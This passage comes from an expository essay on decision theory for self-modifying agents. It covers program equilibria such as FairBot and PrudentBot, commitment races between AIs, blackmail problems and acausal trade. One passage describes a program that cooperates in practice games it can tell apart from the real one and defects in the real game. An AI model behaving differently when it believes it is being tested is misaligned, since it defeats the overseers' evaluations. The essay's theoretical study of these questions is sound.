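A partner can also come into existence after the rewrite and still give Ada no reason to cooperate. Suppose an engineer builds a new agent at noon and gives it only a scan of Ada from 6am. The agent works out from the scan what she must have installed, and moves accordingly. It would have done the same if she had installed something else. The same is true of a copy restored at noon from a 6am backup. Arbital's advice to cooperate with clones made after 7am and defect against those made before it therefore assumes that each clone is made from the code Ada is running at that moment.

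The 6am twin could also qualify as a partner, if each successor reads the other's code before it moves. Ada and her twin would then each want a successor whose move depends on the code it reads. It isn't obvious what two such successors would do when they met.

### Programs that cooperate conditionally

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and then makes the player's move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would do better if only that player switched programs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

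Tennenholtz's example program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone.

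CliqueBot defects against any program whose code differs from its own, so two CliqueBots that differ only in how they encode their instructions will defect against each other. A more flexible program would cooperate with any program that cooperates with it, however that program was written. It could try to predict whether the other program will cooperate by simulating it, but if the other program does the same, each simulation contains another simulation and neither program ever moves.

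FairBot avoids this problem by looking for a proof. It cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. If everything the system proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. For any statement φ that Peano Arithmetic can express, if Peano Arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it also proves φ.

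Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of φ, each FairBot could prove that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and φ would be true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this implication from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves φ, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate. The argument still works if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different formal systems.

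A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Two of these programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The result depends on what they do when they find no proof. A mirror-image program defects if it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. With a high enough limit, two such programs prove that they will both defect, and they do. Against the length-limited FairBot, the mirror-image program cooperates and gets 0.

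*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a small change that also makes simulation work. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and all the others copy that move. With ε = 5%, this takes about 20 levels on average. However, the program also cooperates with a defector 5% of the time.

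FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get this extra point. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

### Which program Ada would install

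Suppose Ada's successor and Ben's program will read each other's code before they move. The table shows what Ada's successor would get.

| Ada installs | Ben's program always defects | Ben's program always cooperates | Ben's program is FairBot | Ben's program is PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

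PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three programs in every column. So Ada can install it without knowing which of the four Ben has chosen, and she expects to gain if there is any chance he has chosen FairBot or PrudentBot. She treats his choice of program as fixed, but not the move that program makes after reading hers. The same reasoning leads two 6am twins to cooperate if their successors can read each other's code, and neither twin has to think her choice determines what the other installs.

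Ada's successor has to make its cooperation conditional. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't result from a one-sided unconditional commitment, but it can become stable if each player commits to cooperate on condition that the other does. People can exploit unconditional generosity. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer was recently blamed in part for its bankruptcy.

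PrudentBot isn't the best program against every possible partner. For example, a partner that cooperates only with unconditional cooperators would defect against it. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining a best program in general, so Ada's choice still depends on whom she expects to meet.

It also matters when Ben's program makes its decision. Arbital concludes that a CDT agent will defect against a FairBot that has already moved. Likewise, if Ben's FairBot read Ada's old code at 6am and sealed its move in an envelope, she installs a defector, just as she installs a two-boxer after an early scan. FairBot also defected, because it had found no proof that her successor would cooperate, so both sides get 1. An LDT agent in her place would install a cooperator, and a FairBot able to prove this would have sealed a cooperative move.

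Ben's program must also read the part of the code that determines the successor's move. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if she could replace any program she might submit with one that makes whatever move she likes and looks the same to the other player. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game have the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means mutual defection. Suppose Ben can only run Ada's successor on practice games, and the successor can tell them from the real game. Ada would then install a program that cooperates in practice and defects at 9am. Ben would see the same behaviour from this program as from one that cooperates at 9am, so g₁ = g₂.

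### Bargaining and commitment races

The Prisoner's Dilemma leaves little to bargain over, since mutual cooperation is the obvious deal, but most trades could happen on many different terms. Suppose Ada and Ben find 100 acres of unclaimed land, and neither can use any of it until they agree how to divide it. Ada could install a successor that rejects any deal giving it less than 60 acres. If Ben is a CDT agent who reads the successor's code before he settles his own terms, he will accept 40 acres, because the alternative is nothing. But Ben can also install a successor that insists on 60. If each does so before reading the other's code, the demands add up to 120 acres and neither gets any land.

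Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes this as a race to commit before the other side does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out her steering wheel, but if both do so at once they crash. Kokotajlo points out that committing first doesn't mean committing earlier by the clock. Agents give in to the commitments they know about when they choose, so a commitment the other side hasn't yet discovered gains nothing, however old it is. The same condition determined which partners Ada should cooperate with.

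The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, used a similar example in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out about the other's.

Whether Ada would take this risk depends on the probability, h, that Ben locks in his demand before he can read hers. Suppose that she and Ben would get 50 acres each if neither locked in a demand, and that an agent who waits will accept 40 acres if the other has locked in 60. Locking in is then worth 60(1 − h) acres to Ada, and waiting is worth 40h + 50(1 − h). She locks in if h is below 20%. If she puts it at 10%, she expects 54 acres from locking in and 49 from waiting.

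A 6am twin makes this more dangerous. If Ada thinks her twin has a 10% chance of locking in a demand, her twin thinks the same about her, so both lock in and get nothing. Ada might notice that they reason alike and raise her estimate. But if she raised it above 20%, she and her twin would both wait, and the new estimate would be too high. The stable solution is for each to lock in with probability 20%. They then clash 4% of the time and expect 48 acres each, slightly less than if neither could lock in a demand.

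Bargaining, like predictors, gives Ada a reason to rewrite herself as early as possible. But the earlier an agent rewrites itself, the less it knows about whom it will meet and what they will consider reasonable. Kokotajlo says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. He imagines two AIs that rewrite themselves to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. One considers a demand unfair if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, and the other if it exceeds the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They end up at war when they meet years later.

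These two standards can differ considerably. Suppose Ada can use at most 50 of the 100 acres, while Ben can use all of them. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 50 acres. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so Ada gets 33⅓ acres and Ben gets 66⅔. If Ada's successor insists on the first division and Ben's on the second, they demand about 117 acres between them, even though each asks only for what is fair by its own standard.

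Making commitments conditional doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ada could install a successor that drops its demand if Ben has already made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the other side could exploit this by making a high demand, which gives Ada a reason to keep her demand unconditional. Arbital suggests that an agent should sometimes accept an offer it considers unfair, with a probability just low enough that the other side doesn't profit from making it. If Ada's successor regards 50 acres as fair and Ben offers 33⅓, it would accept slightly less than 75% of the time. Ben would then expect slightly less than 50 acres, so a low offer gains him nothing. If he sincerely believes his offer is fair, they still fail to reach a deal about a quarter of the time, which is much better than certain conflict. Arbital presents this as an informal proposal, and nobody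 has derived a standard of fairness that all such agents would share.

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* was more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argued that an agent could resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

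Other researchers have tried to make clashes less harmful without settling who should get what. They study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) observes that work on program games has concentrated on equilibria and paid little attention to players who fail to coordinate on one. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) argues that agents might need a safe Pareto improvement even if they can make credible joint commitments, because they may be unable to agree on a deal when they disagree about what would happen without it.

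In one version, both sides keep their original demands but agree in advance on a fallback that leaves neither worse off than if it had given in. If Ada and Ben both demand 60 acres, each gets 40 and 20 go unused. That is much better than getting nothing, but it makes high demands safer. Locking in 60 acres is now worth 60(1 − h) + 40h to Ada, which is more than waiting is worth unless Ben is certain to lock in. If both lock in for this reason, each gets 40 acres, when they could have expected 48 without the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more. It considers the exact form of that condition an open question.

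## A blackmailer who has read the old code

Anyone who can predict Ada well enough to trade with her can also predict whether she would give in to a threat. Soares and Fallenstein describe two blackmail problems. In one, a CDT agent protects itself by rewriting its code before the blackmailer reads it. In the other, the blackmailer has already read the code, and the agent chooses to stay vulnerable.

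### Counterfactual Blackmail

Suppose Ada is a program that trades on the stock market and has become very rich. An AI researcher with a reputation for honesty obtains her source code, which lets him predict her behaviour perfectly. He has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus would activate after a day unless Ada pays $100 million. He would send her proof that the virus is in place and demand the money. He is cautious, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure that she will pay. Soares and Fallenstein call this Counterfactual Blackmail.

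If Ada is still a CDT agent when the demand arrives, she pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If she were going to refuse, he would foresee that too and leave her alone.

Now suppose Ada can rewrite herself before he reads her code. Let d₁ be the probability that he releases the virus if she installs a successor that refuses to pay, and d₂ the probability that he releases it if she installs one that pays. In millions of dollars, and taking the damage to be exactly $150 million,

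V(refuser) = −150 × d₁

V(payer) = −100 × d₂.

Since he will read the new code, d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 1. The refuser loses nothing and the payer loses $100 million, so Ada installs the refuser. She would pay almost $100 million for the chance.

### Retro Blackmail

In the Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher already has Ada's original code when she gets the chance to rewrite herself, but he hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus. He knows she can rewrite herself, so he works out from the original code what she will do. The payoffs are the same as before.

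Soares and Fallenstein think Ada should clearly install refusal. The researcher would deduce from the original code that she was going to do this, so he would not release the virus. But a CDT agent doesn't install it. She reasons about what they call an instance of her original code, meaning the agent whose choices the researcher works out when he studies that code. The table shows what she thinks could happen.

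| | The instance would install refusal, so there is no virus | The instance would stay willing to pay, so the researcher releases the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Ada installs refusal | $0 | −$150 million |
| Ada stays willing to pay | $0 | −$100 million |

Ada holds the instance's choice fixed, because nothing she does now can affect it. If the instance would install refusal, the researcher leaves her alone whatever she does. If the instance would stay willing to pay, he releases the virus, and refusing costs her an extra $50 million. Installing refusal therefore can't help her and might hurt her, so she leaves herself as she is. The researcher has predicted this, so he releases the virus and she pays.

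Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory that supports a different argument. The instance has Ada's code and is considering the same rewrite, so it will reach the same conclusion, and the two entries in the table where they choose differently can't occur. If she installs refusal, the instance does too, and anyone who studies the original code will see that threatening her is pointless. If she doesn't, neither does the instance, and the researcher blackmails her. She therefore loses $100 million if she doesn't install refusal and nothing if she does.

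Ada can agree that her choice will match the instance's and still treat the instance's choice as fixed, as she did with her 6am twin. Her reasoning would change if she thought she might be the instance, running inside the researcher's simulation, because the instance's choice affects what he does. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies beliefs of this kind.

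Ada would even pay to stay vulnerable. Suppose that after the researcher has taken the original code, an engineer offers to patch her so that she refuses to pay. If p is her probability that the instance would stay willing to pay, she expects the patch to cost her p × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that p could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and in that case she would pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

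A causal decision theorist can defend Ada's decision to pay. Once the virus is in place, refusing costs $50 million more than paying and doesn't undo the researcher's decision. According to Schwarz, defenders of functional decision theory judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, and by that standard refusing is better. Someone who judges each act by its effects can accept that Ada would be richer if she were a refuser and still deny that she has any reason to refuse. But even if this defence is right, she may keep losing money to such researchers.

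### Why further rewrites don't help

Soares and Fallenstein raise the problem to answer a natural objection to their research, that programmers needn't work out the right decision theory first if an intelligent machine can improve its own way of making decisions. They agree that a CDT agent would remove many of its own weaknesses, but it would not remove this one, because by its own standards it isn't a weakness.

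They explain this in terms of an agent's optimisation target, which is its preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Ada's preferences stay the same, but if she keeps using CDT, her optimisation target drifts because she can influence less and less of what matters to her. She can stop the drift at 7am by installing son-of-CDT, which judges everything, including later rewrites, by a causal calculation made at 7am. By that calculation, refusing to pay someone who relied on the old code is a mistake, so son-of-CDT never rewrites itself to refuse such a person.

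Rewriting herself sooner doesn't help Ada against a blackmailer who has read her original code, because even a rewrite in her first moment wouldn't change what that code was.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent would neither make the rewrite they recommend nor adopt any decision procedure that would make it. A CDT agent therefore wouldn't turn itself into an LDT agent, even if it could rewrite itself without limit.

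Making CDT updateless doesn't solve the problem. In Counterfactual Blackmail, updateless CDT chooses the policy "refuse if the virus appears" because that policy stops the virus from appearing. In Retro Blackmail, it still pays because it evaluates policies by their causal effects, and no policy it could choose affects an instance of the original code.

An agent that refuses in both problems must also consider what follows logically from its algorithm choosing a given policy. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that does this by searching for proofs. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst (here, losing nothing, $100 million or $150 million), then looks for a policy that provably leads to the best one. There is a proof that refusing leads to losing nothing, because the researcher's instance of the algorithm would refuse as well, but no such proof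 for paying, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay. The agent therefore refuses, without needing a chance to rewrite itself. But this method works only if the agent can find a proof that a policy leads to a good outcome, which is a serious limitation in an uncertain world.

The forum user abramdemski argued in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015) that a CDT agent would adopt this kind of logical reasoning as well as becoming updateless. In his example, Sandy is updateless but doesn't reason in this way. A predictor offers her favourable bets on distant digits of pi, but only if it expects her to pay when she loses. Once Sandy learns the digit and sees that she has lost, she can rule out winning as logically impossible. Paying then looks like a pure loss, so she would refuse. The predictor therefore never offers her a bet, and she would do better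 if she changed how she reasons.

The argument is informal, and abramdemski acknowledges that he hasn't fully specified how Sandy makes decisions. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't conflict with the result about Retro Blackmail. Sandy gains from changing how she reasons because the predictor will forecast how she behaves after the change. Someone who had only her old code would make the same forecast whether or not she changed, so a CDT agent in her position would have no reason to pay that person when she lost a bet.

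### An EDT agent would rewrite itself too

EDT agents avoid some of this trouble but are vulnerable to another kind of blackmail. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, a trading agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. A scandal would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and perfectly predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million if he sent a message asking for it. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message also explains all this.

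An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because it can infer from paying that there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, whereas refusing would imply a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent that would pay receives the message 99.6% of the time and expects to lose $100.2 million, while an agent that would refuse expects to lose only $600,000, which is the cost of the scandal multiplied by its probability.

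The EDT agent can work this out before any message arrives, when rewriting itself to refuse is much better news than leaving itself alone, so it rewrites itself. If it waits until the message has arrived, rewriting itself to refuse becomes bad news about the scandal, and it no longer wants to. EDT is therefore unstable under self-modification for much the same reason as CDT, but the deadline is different. An EDT agent that considers Retro Blackmail before any virus appears will rewrite itself to refuse, since doing so is evidence that the researcher will predict refusal from its original code. If it hasn't done so by the time it sees the virus, it pays.

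The case also clarifies David Lewis's old complaint that EDT recommends managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the complaint but don't think Newcomb's problem supports it, because functional decision theory and some other rivals of EDT also favour taking one box. In Evidential Blackmail, by contrast, an EDT agent pays while CDT and LDT agents both refuse.

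### Imperfect forecasts and unexpected blackmail

The results for CDT don't require a perfect predictor. Suppose the researcher reads Ada's new code, predicts her successor's choice correctly with probability r, and releases the virus whenever he expects payment. Then d₁ = 1 − r and d₂ = r, and she installs refusal if r is greater than 60%. If r is 90%, she expects to lose $15 million with a refuser and $90 million with a payer. If he has only the old code, d₁ and d₂ are equal and she stays willing to pay, however accurate he is. An LDT agent would use the 60% threshold in both cases, so the two theories disagree about any old-code blackmailer who is right more than 60% of the time.

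Refusal is even more attractive when a cautious researcher reads the new code, because he will rarely release the virus against a refuser by mistake. If he releases it against half of all payers and 1% of refusers, a payer expects to lose $50 million and a refuser $1.5 million.

The researcher's reliance on the old code alone matters much more. He will lose $150 million himself if he is wrong about Ada, so he has good reason to check the code she is running now. If he would call off the blackmail after finding that she would now refuse, his decision depends on the rewrite, so Ada installs refusal. Retro Blackmail therefore requires a blackmailer who can't inspect the new code, or who trusts his deduction so much that nothing he found would change his mind.

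Ada's expectations matter too. Suppose she expects one blackmailer, who has read the new code with probability q and otherwise has only the old code. Her successor won't be able to tell which. Let d be the probability that he releases the virus if he has only the old code. If he predicts perfectly from the new code, installing refusal changes her expected payoff, in millions of dollars, by

V(refuser) − V(payer) = 100q − 50(1 − q)d.

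If q is greater than one third, this is positive even when d is 1, so Ada installs refusal whatever she believes about old-code blackmailers. A blackmailer with the old code can work this out, so he leaves her alone as well.

When q is below one third, her expectations can be self-fulfilling. At q = 10%, for example, she installs refusal if d is below about 22%. If she is confident that a blackmailer who has read the old code would leave her alone, she installs refusal to deter one who has read the new code, and the one who has read the old code does leave her alone. If she is sure that he would threaten her, she stays willing to pay, and he does threaten her. CDT alone doesn't settle which happens.

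Ada can end up worse off if her successor is better informed. If it will know which code a blackmailer has read, she programs it to refuse those who have read the new code and pay those who relied on the old code. Blackmailers who have read the old code can predict this and will threaten her. A blackmailer gains nothing, however, if he looks for the old code only after reading the new program and seeing that it pays some people. His decision to look depended on the rewrite, so Ada would have her successor refuse him.

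If Ada has never considered Retro Blackmail, she sees no value in making an exception for old-code blackmailers. Even if she gives it a one-in-a-million chance, the exception is worth at most $50 to her. She might then install a plain LDT agent because it is simpler, and anyone who studied her original code would expect her to refuse. She is vulnerable only if she takes the threat seriously enough to prepare to give in.

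### Acting as if already committed

Since Ada would have liked to commit herself before anyone read her code, she could behave as if she had. The forum post *Why isn't the following decision theory optimal?* proposes this as a general rule, called Nameless Decision Theory. In its original form, the rule is to do what a CDT agent would have wished to commit to if it had known it would be in its current situation.

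A commenter noticed that this rule fails in ordinary blackmail, because an agent that is certain it will be blackmailed would want to commit to paying. The author therefore revised the rule so that the imagined agent considers its current situation only as a possibility. The agent then takes into account that committing to refuse makes blackmail less likely, so it commits to refusing.

The author says that an agent following this rule would refuse in Retro Blackmail even if the researcher had its original CDT code, because it would act as though it had committed before he obtained that code. But the author accepts that a pure CDT agent would never adopt the rule. At 7am, Ada sees that if the researcher released the virus, a successor following the rule would lose $50 million more than one that paid. Pretending to have committed earlier would not change the researcher's forecast. The author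 answers that people can adopt the rule anyway because they aren't pure CDT agents.

In the discussion *Is CDT with precommitment enough?*, one participant similarly suggests that functional decision theory is just CDT plus a commitment to act in every problem as one would wish to have committed to act. Others reply that people can rarely bind themselves in this way. Someone who resolves today to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to do it. Ada can bind herself by rewriting her code, but in Retro Blackmail she has no reason to make the commitment.

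*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* urges readers to make what it calls the great commitment, which is to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. This includes refusing blackmailers who relied on the agent's old code. A CDT agent expects to lose by refusing them, so the commitment is not tautologically good for that agent, despite the post's claim. The post replies that people, and probably almost all other agents, can ignore this problem because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. That is plausible for people, but less reassuring for a program whose original code may survive in an exact copy.

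It is also unclear how early the imagined commitment should be. If the researcher scanned the code Ada was running at 6am, a commitment at 5am would have been early enough. If he has the code she started with, she has to imagine committing before she existed. The person who proposed the Nameless rule suggests going back to before the beginning of the universe. Another commenter warns that this could change what an agent cares about. An agent that commits before someone copies it will want each copy to value the other's rewards as much as its own. If it commits before it knows who it will be, it may give no special weight to its own interests.

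Soares objected in the comments that imagining an earlier commitment helps only if the connection between two agents comes from an earlier event, such as the copying of one agent's code. He describes two alien species that each build an AI soon after the universe begins, too far apart for either to affect the other. The AIs spread outwards, meet and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they reason alike, their choices may be linked, but no commitment by either, however early, could have influenced the other. The proposer thought they should defect unless they could inspect each other's code and found it identical. Soares thought a good theory should let them cooperate, but that it would need an account of how one algorithm's choice logically affects a similar one, which nobody had worked out.

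## A trading partner in a distant part of the universe

The machines in Soares's example start out too far apart to affect each other, but they eventually meet. Many pairs of agents in a large universe will never meet, because the space between them expands too fast for light to cross. They could trade only by predicting each other. A CDT agent can't influence such a partner by rewriting itself, so it would build a successor that refuses the trade.

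### Oesterheld's proposal

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) argues that agents in separate regions of the universe should nevertheless help each other. It starts from a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each send in the letter C or the letter D, without communicating. Sending C adds $2 to each other player's winnings, and sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. Each player gets $38 if everyone sends C but only $5 if everyone sends D. Yet whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D than by sending C.

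Hofstadter thought that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, for the reason Rapoport gave in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He called this superrationality. When he ran a similar game with friends and colleagues in 1983, fourteen defected and six cooperated, and he complained that some of the six had cooperated for the wrong reasons.

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide. He applies it to a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to contain many agents who think as we do and whom we can never observe. In his example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a place where little suffering remains. She can either reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 by her own values, or do something worth 100 to agents elsewhere with other values, such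 as founding a happy society that produces art and science. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art has nearly all the art she could want, but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the two think alike, each can take her own decision to help as evidence that the other helps too. If both help, each gives up 1 and gains 100.

When many agents are involved, Oesterheld recommends that they all maximise the same weighted sum of their values. An agent may then help someone who cannot help her, because her choice may be correlated with that of a third agent who can. But she gains nothing by helping agents who don't reason this way. The proposal is now better known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

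Oesterheld distinguishes cooperation between similar agents from acausal trade in a narrower sense, in which each side has a detailed model of the other, such as its source code. Such models can lead to endless simulation, with each side simulating the other simulating it. The forum post *Acausal normalcy* recommends addressing this problem with arguments or proofs like FairBot's. Oesterheld's agents avoid it because they rely on their similarity, so he thinks that people could take part as well as machines. Both arrangements count as acausal trade in the broader sense. The online reference entry *Acausal Trade* also allows for partners who have no direct evidence that the other exists.

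### What the trade is worth to a CDT agent

Suppose Ada is about to rewrite herself and faces a choice like the one in Oesterheld's example. She wants gardens, wherever they are, and her region has room for one more. With the same effort, her successor could build 100 libraries. A distant partner who wants libraries could likewise give up one library to plant 100 gardens. Ada considers adding code that would make her successor build the libraries.

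Let g₁ be the probability that the partner would plant the gardens if Ada included the clause, and g₂ the probability that it would plant them if she left the clause out. Counting only gardens,

V(clause) = 100g₁

V(no clause) = 100g₂ + 1.

Ada includes the clause if g₁ − g₂ is greater than 1%. This threshold is much lower than the 50% she needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the partner can give her so much. But her rewrite has no effect on the partner, so g₁ and g₂ are equal and the clause lowers V(s) by exactly 1.

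Ada expects one fewer garden with the clause than without it, whether she is 99% sure that the partner will plant the gardens or 99% sure that it won't. The number of partners doesn't matter either. If a million of them would each plant 100 gardens, she expects 100 million gardens with the clause and 100 million and one without it.

She therefore has a reason to leave the clause out. If someone else had put it into her successor's code, she would give up almost a whole garden to have it removed. She would be indifferent only if the libraries used no resources that she could otherwise put into gardens, for example because her region had no room for another garden.

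An EDT agent would evaluate the clause by what including it indicates about the partner. If including it raised her probability that the partner would plant the gardens by two percentage points, the expected gain would be 100 × 0.02 − 1 = 1 garden. An LDT agent might also include it if her partner runs a similar algorithm. Both agents could agree with Ada on every fact about the partner.

Now suppose the distant partner is also a CDT agent, with the same code as Ada and the corresponding choice. Both leave out the clause, so Ada gets one garden instead of the 100 she could have had, and her partner gets one library. They are in the same position as the 6am twins, except that they lose far more by not cooperating. Neither can read the other's code, so neither can make the trade safe by installing something like PrudentBot.

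For people who accept Oesterheld's argument, large numbers also affect how risky a long shot is. If a billion agents make correlated choices, and each takes a one-in-a-million chance of doing something very good, about a thousand should succeed. A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* argues that this can make a long shot much less of a gamble, although some risk remains if the agents tend to fail for the same reasons. Ada ignores this effect because she holds the other agents' choices fixed and considers only her own successor's one-in-a-million chance.

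Ada also stands to lose much more by installing a plain LDT agent when distant trade is possible. That shortcut could be reasonable if she only had to worry about an occasional early scan, but Oesterheld's traders may devote most of their resources to other agents' values. In his simplest case, m equally powerful civilisations each get a 1/m share of the influence over what every one of them does. If m is 100, Ada's goals have 1% of the influence in her own region and 1% in each of the other 99.

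These shares add up to as much influence as Ada started with, and everyone can gain because each region provides what it can produce most efficiently. But Ada thinks that what she installs won't affect her influence in the other 99 regions. The only effect she sees from installing a trader is that her goals would lose 99% of their influence at home. If she believes the universe is large and full of traders, she has a strong reason to make sure her successor isn't one.

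### What Oesterheld says about self-modification

Oesterheld discusses whether a CDT agent would rewrite itself to accept his proposal. He imagines that Omega visits you one morning. It will copy you that night, and the next day you and the copies will play the donation game for a thousand times the usual stakes. Omega leaves you a book on how to commit yourself to anything by self-hypnosis.

If you use CDT and care only about your own winnings, you should read the book, for the same reason that Ada installs a cooperator before an 8am copying. You and your copies will then each get $38,000 instead of $5,000. You could also make a general commitment that covers every problem of this kind, as Ada does when she installs son-of-CDT.

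Oesterheld points out that even this general commitment covers only copies and models based on a later version of you. It doesn't extend to agents in distant parts of the universe, whom your present code does not affect. He concludes that CDT's self-modification is not enough for his proposal. The calculation for Ada gives the slightly stronger result that her successor has a positive reason not to help these agents.

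### Four kinds of partner

A partner may be out of reach for reasons other than distance. The table shows what the clause is worth to Ada if the partner predicts perfectly from whatever information it uses.

| Partner | What its decision depends on | Change in V(s) from the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Has already acted | Events before the rewrite | −1 |
| Lies where no signal from the rewrite can arrive | Events the rewrite cannot affect | −1 |
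| Will act later, but models Ada only from facts older than the rewrite | Ada's old code, or the kind of agent she was | −1 |
| Will act later, after inspecting the successor | The code Ada installs | +99 |

Suppose Ada looks through a telescope and sees a galaxy full of gardens. Its inhabitants planted them two billion years ago because they predicted that agents like her would build libraries in return. The gardens exist whatever decision procedure she installs, so she has no reason to build the libraries.

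An EDT agent who had seen the gardens wouldn't build them either. Oesterheld makes this point with a version of the donation game in which a postal worker reads the players' cards and tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. His forecasts are almost always right, so her own choice gives her hardly any further evidence about the others, and she defects too. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". An EDT agent can trade with partners she will never see, but loses her reason to trade as soon as she finds out what they did. An updateless agent would repay the inhabitants of the galaxy even after seeing their gardens.

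Partners who rely on old facts are easy to overlook, because they may live close enough to learn about the rewrite. Suppose a civilisation 1,000 light years away will decide in 10,000 years whether to plant gardens. News of Ada's rewrite could arrive long before then. But the civilisation has already worked out from biology and physics what sort of machines a species like ours tends to build, so it never looks for the news and would make the same decision whatever Ada installed.

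Oesterheld expects people to learn about distant agents in much the same way. He suggests inferring their likely values from biological evolution and the study of cultures. Many partners in his scheme would therefore be useless to Ada even if they were nearby.

The remaining partners are those who will inspect Ada's successor. If such a partner reads the code and predicts correctly with probability r, the clause is worth 100(2r − 1) − 1 gardens, which is positive when r is above 50.5%. At r = 90% it is worth 79 gardens, so Ada includes it.

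She doesn't always need to rewrite herself to trade with a partner that can observe her. If the partner waits to see the libraries before planting any gardens, an ordinary CDT agent will build them, because building them causes the partner to plant the gardens. The rewrite helps if the partner decides by reading the successor's code, and the successor has to build the libraries when doing so can no longer influence the partner.

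Ada may not know which kind of partner her successor will meet. Let w be the probability that the partner will inspect the successor and predict it perfectly, and suppose that otherwise the partner's decision doesn't depend on the rewrite. If the successor can't tell these cases apart, the clause is worth 100w − 1 gardens. Ada includes it if w is greater than 1%, and at w = 5% it is worth four gardens. Her successor might therefore help quite a few partners who never looked at its code, but Ada can exclude those who are definitely out of range.

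In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) similarly distinguishes a copy in the next room from a copy in the next universe. Someone who plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy in the next room will interact with it afterwards. He calls the trade "fully" acausal only if the two agents' futures never interact either. This matters to Ada because a partner in the next room, unlike one in another universe, may find out what she installed and treat her successor accordingly. That could give her a reason to cooperate even if the partner had already made its first move without looking at her code.

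Arbital places son-of-CDT "somewhere in the middle" between CDT and updateless decision theory, which can bargain across the multiverse. Which of the two son-of-CDT resembles depends on the partner. It acts much like an updateless agent when a partner reads its code, but it is as unwilling as an ordinary CDT agent to trade with a partner that the rewrite cannot affect.

### How much of the universe the rewrite can affect

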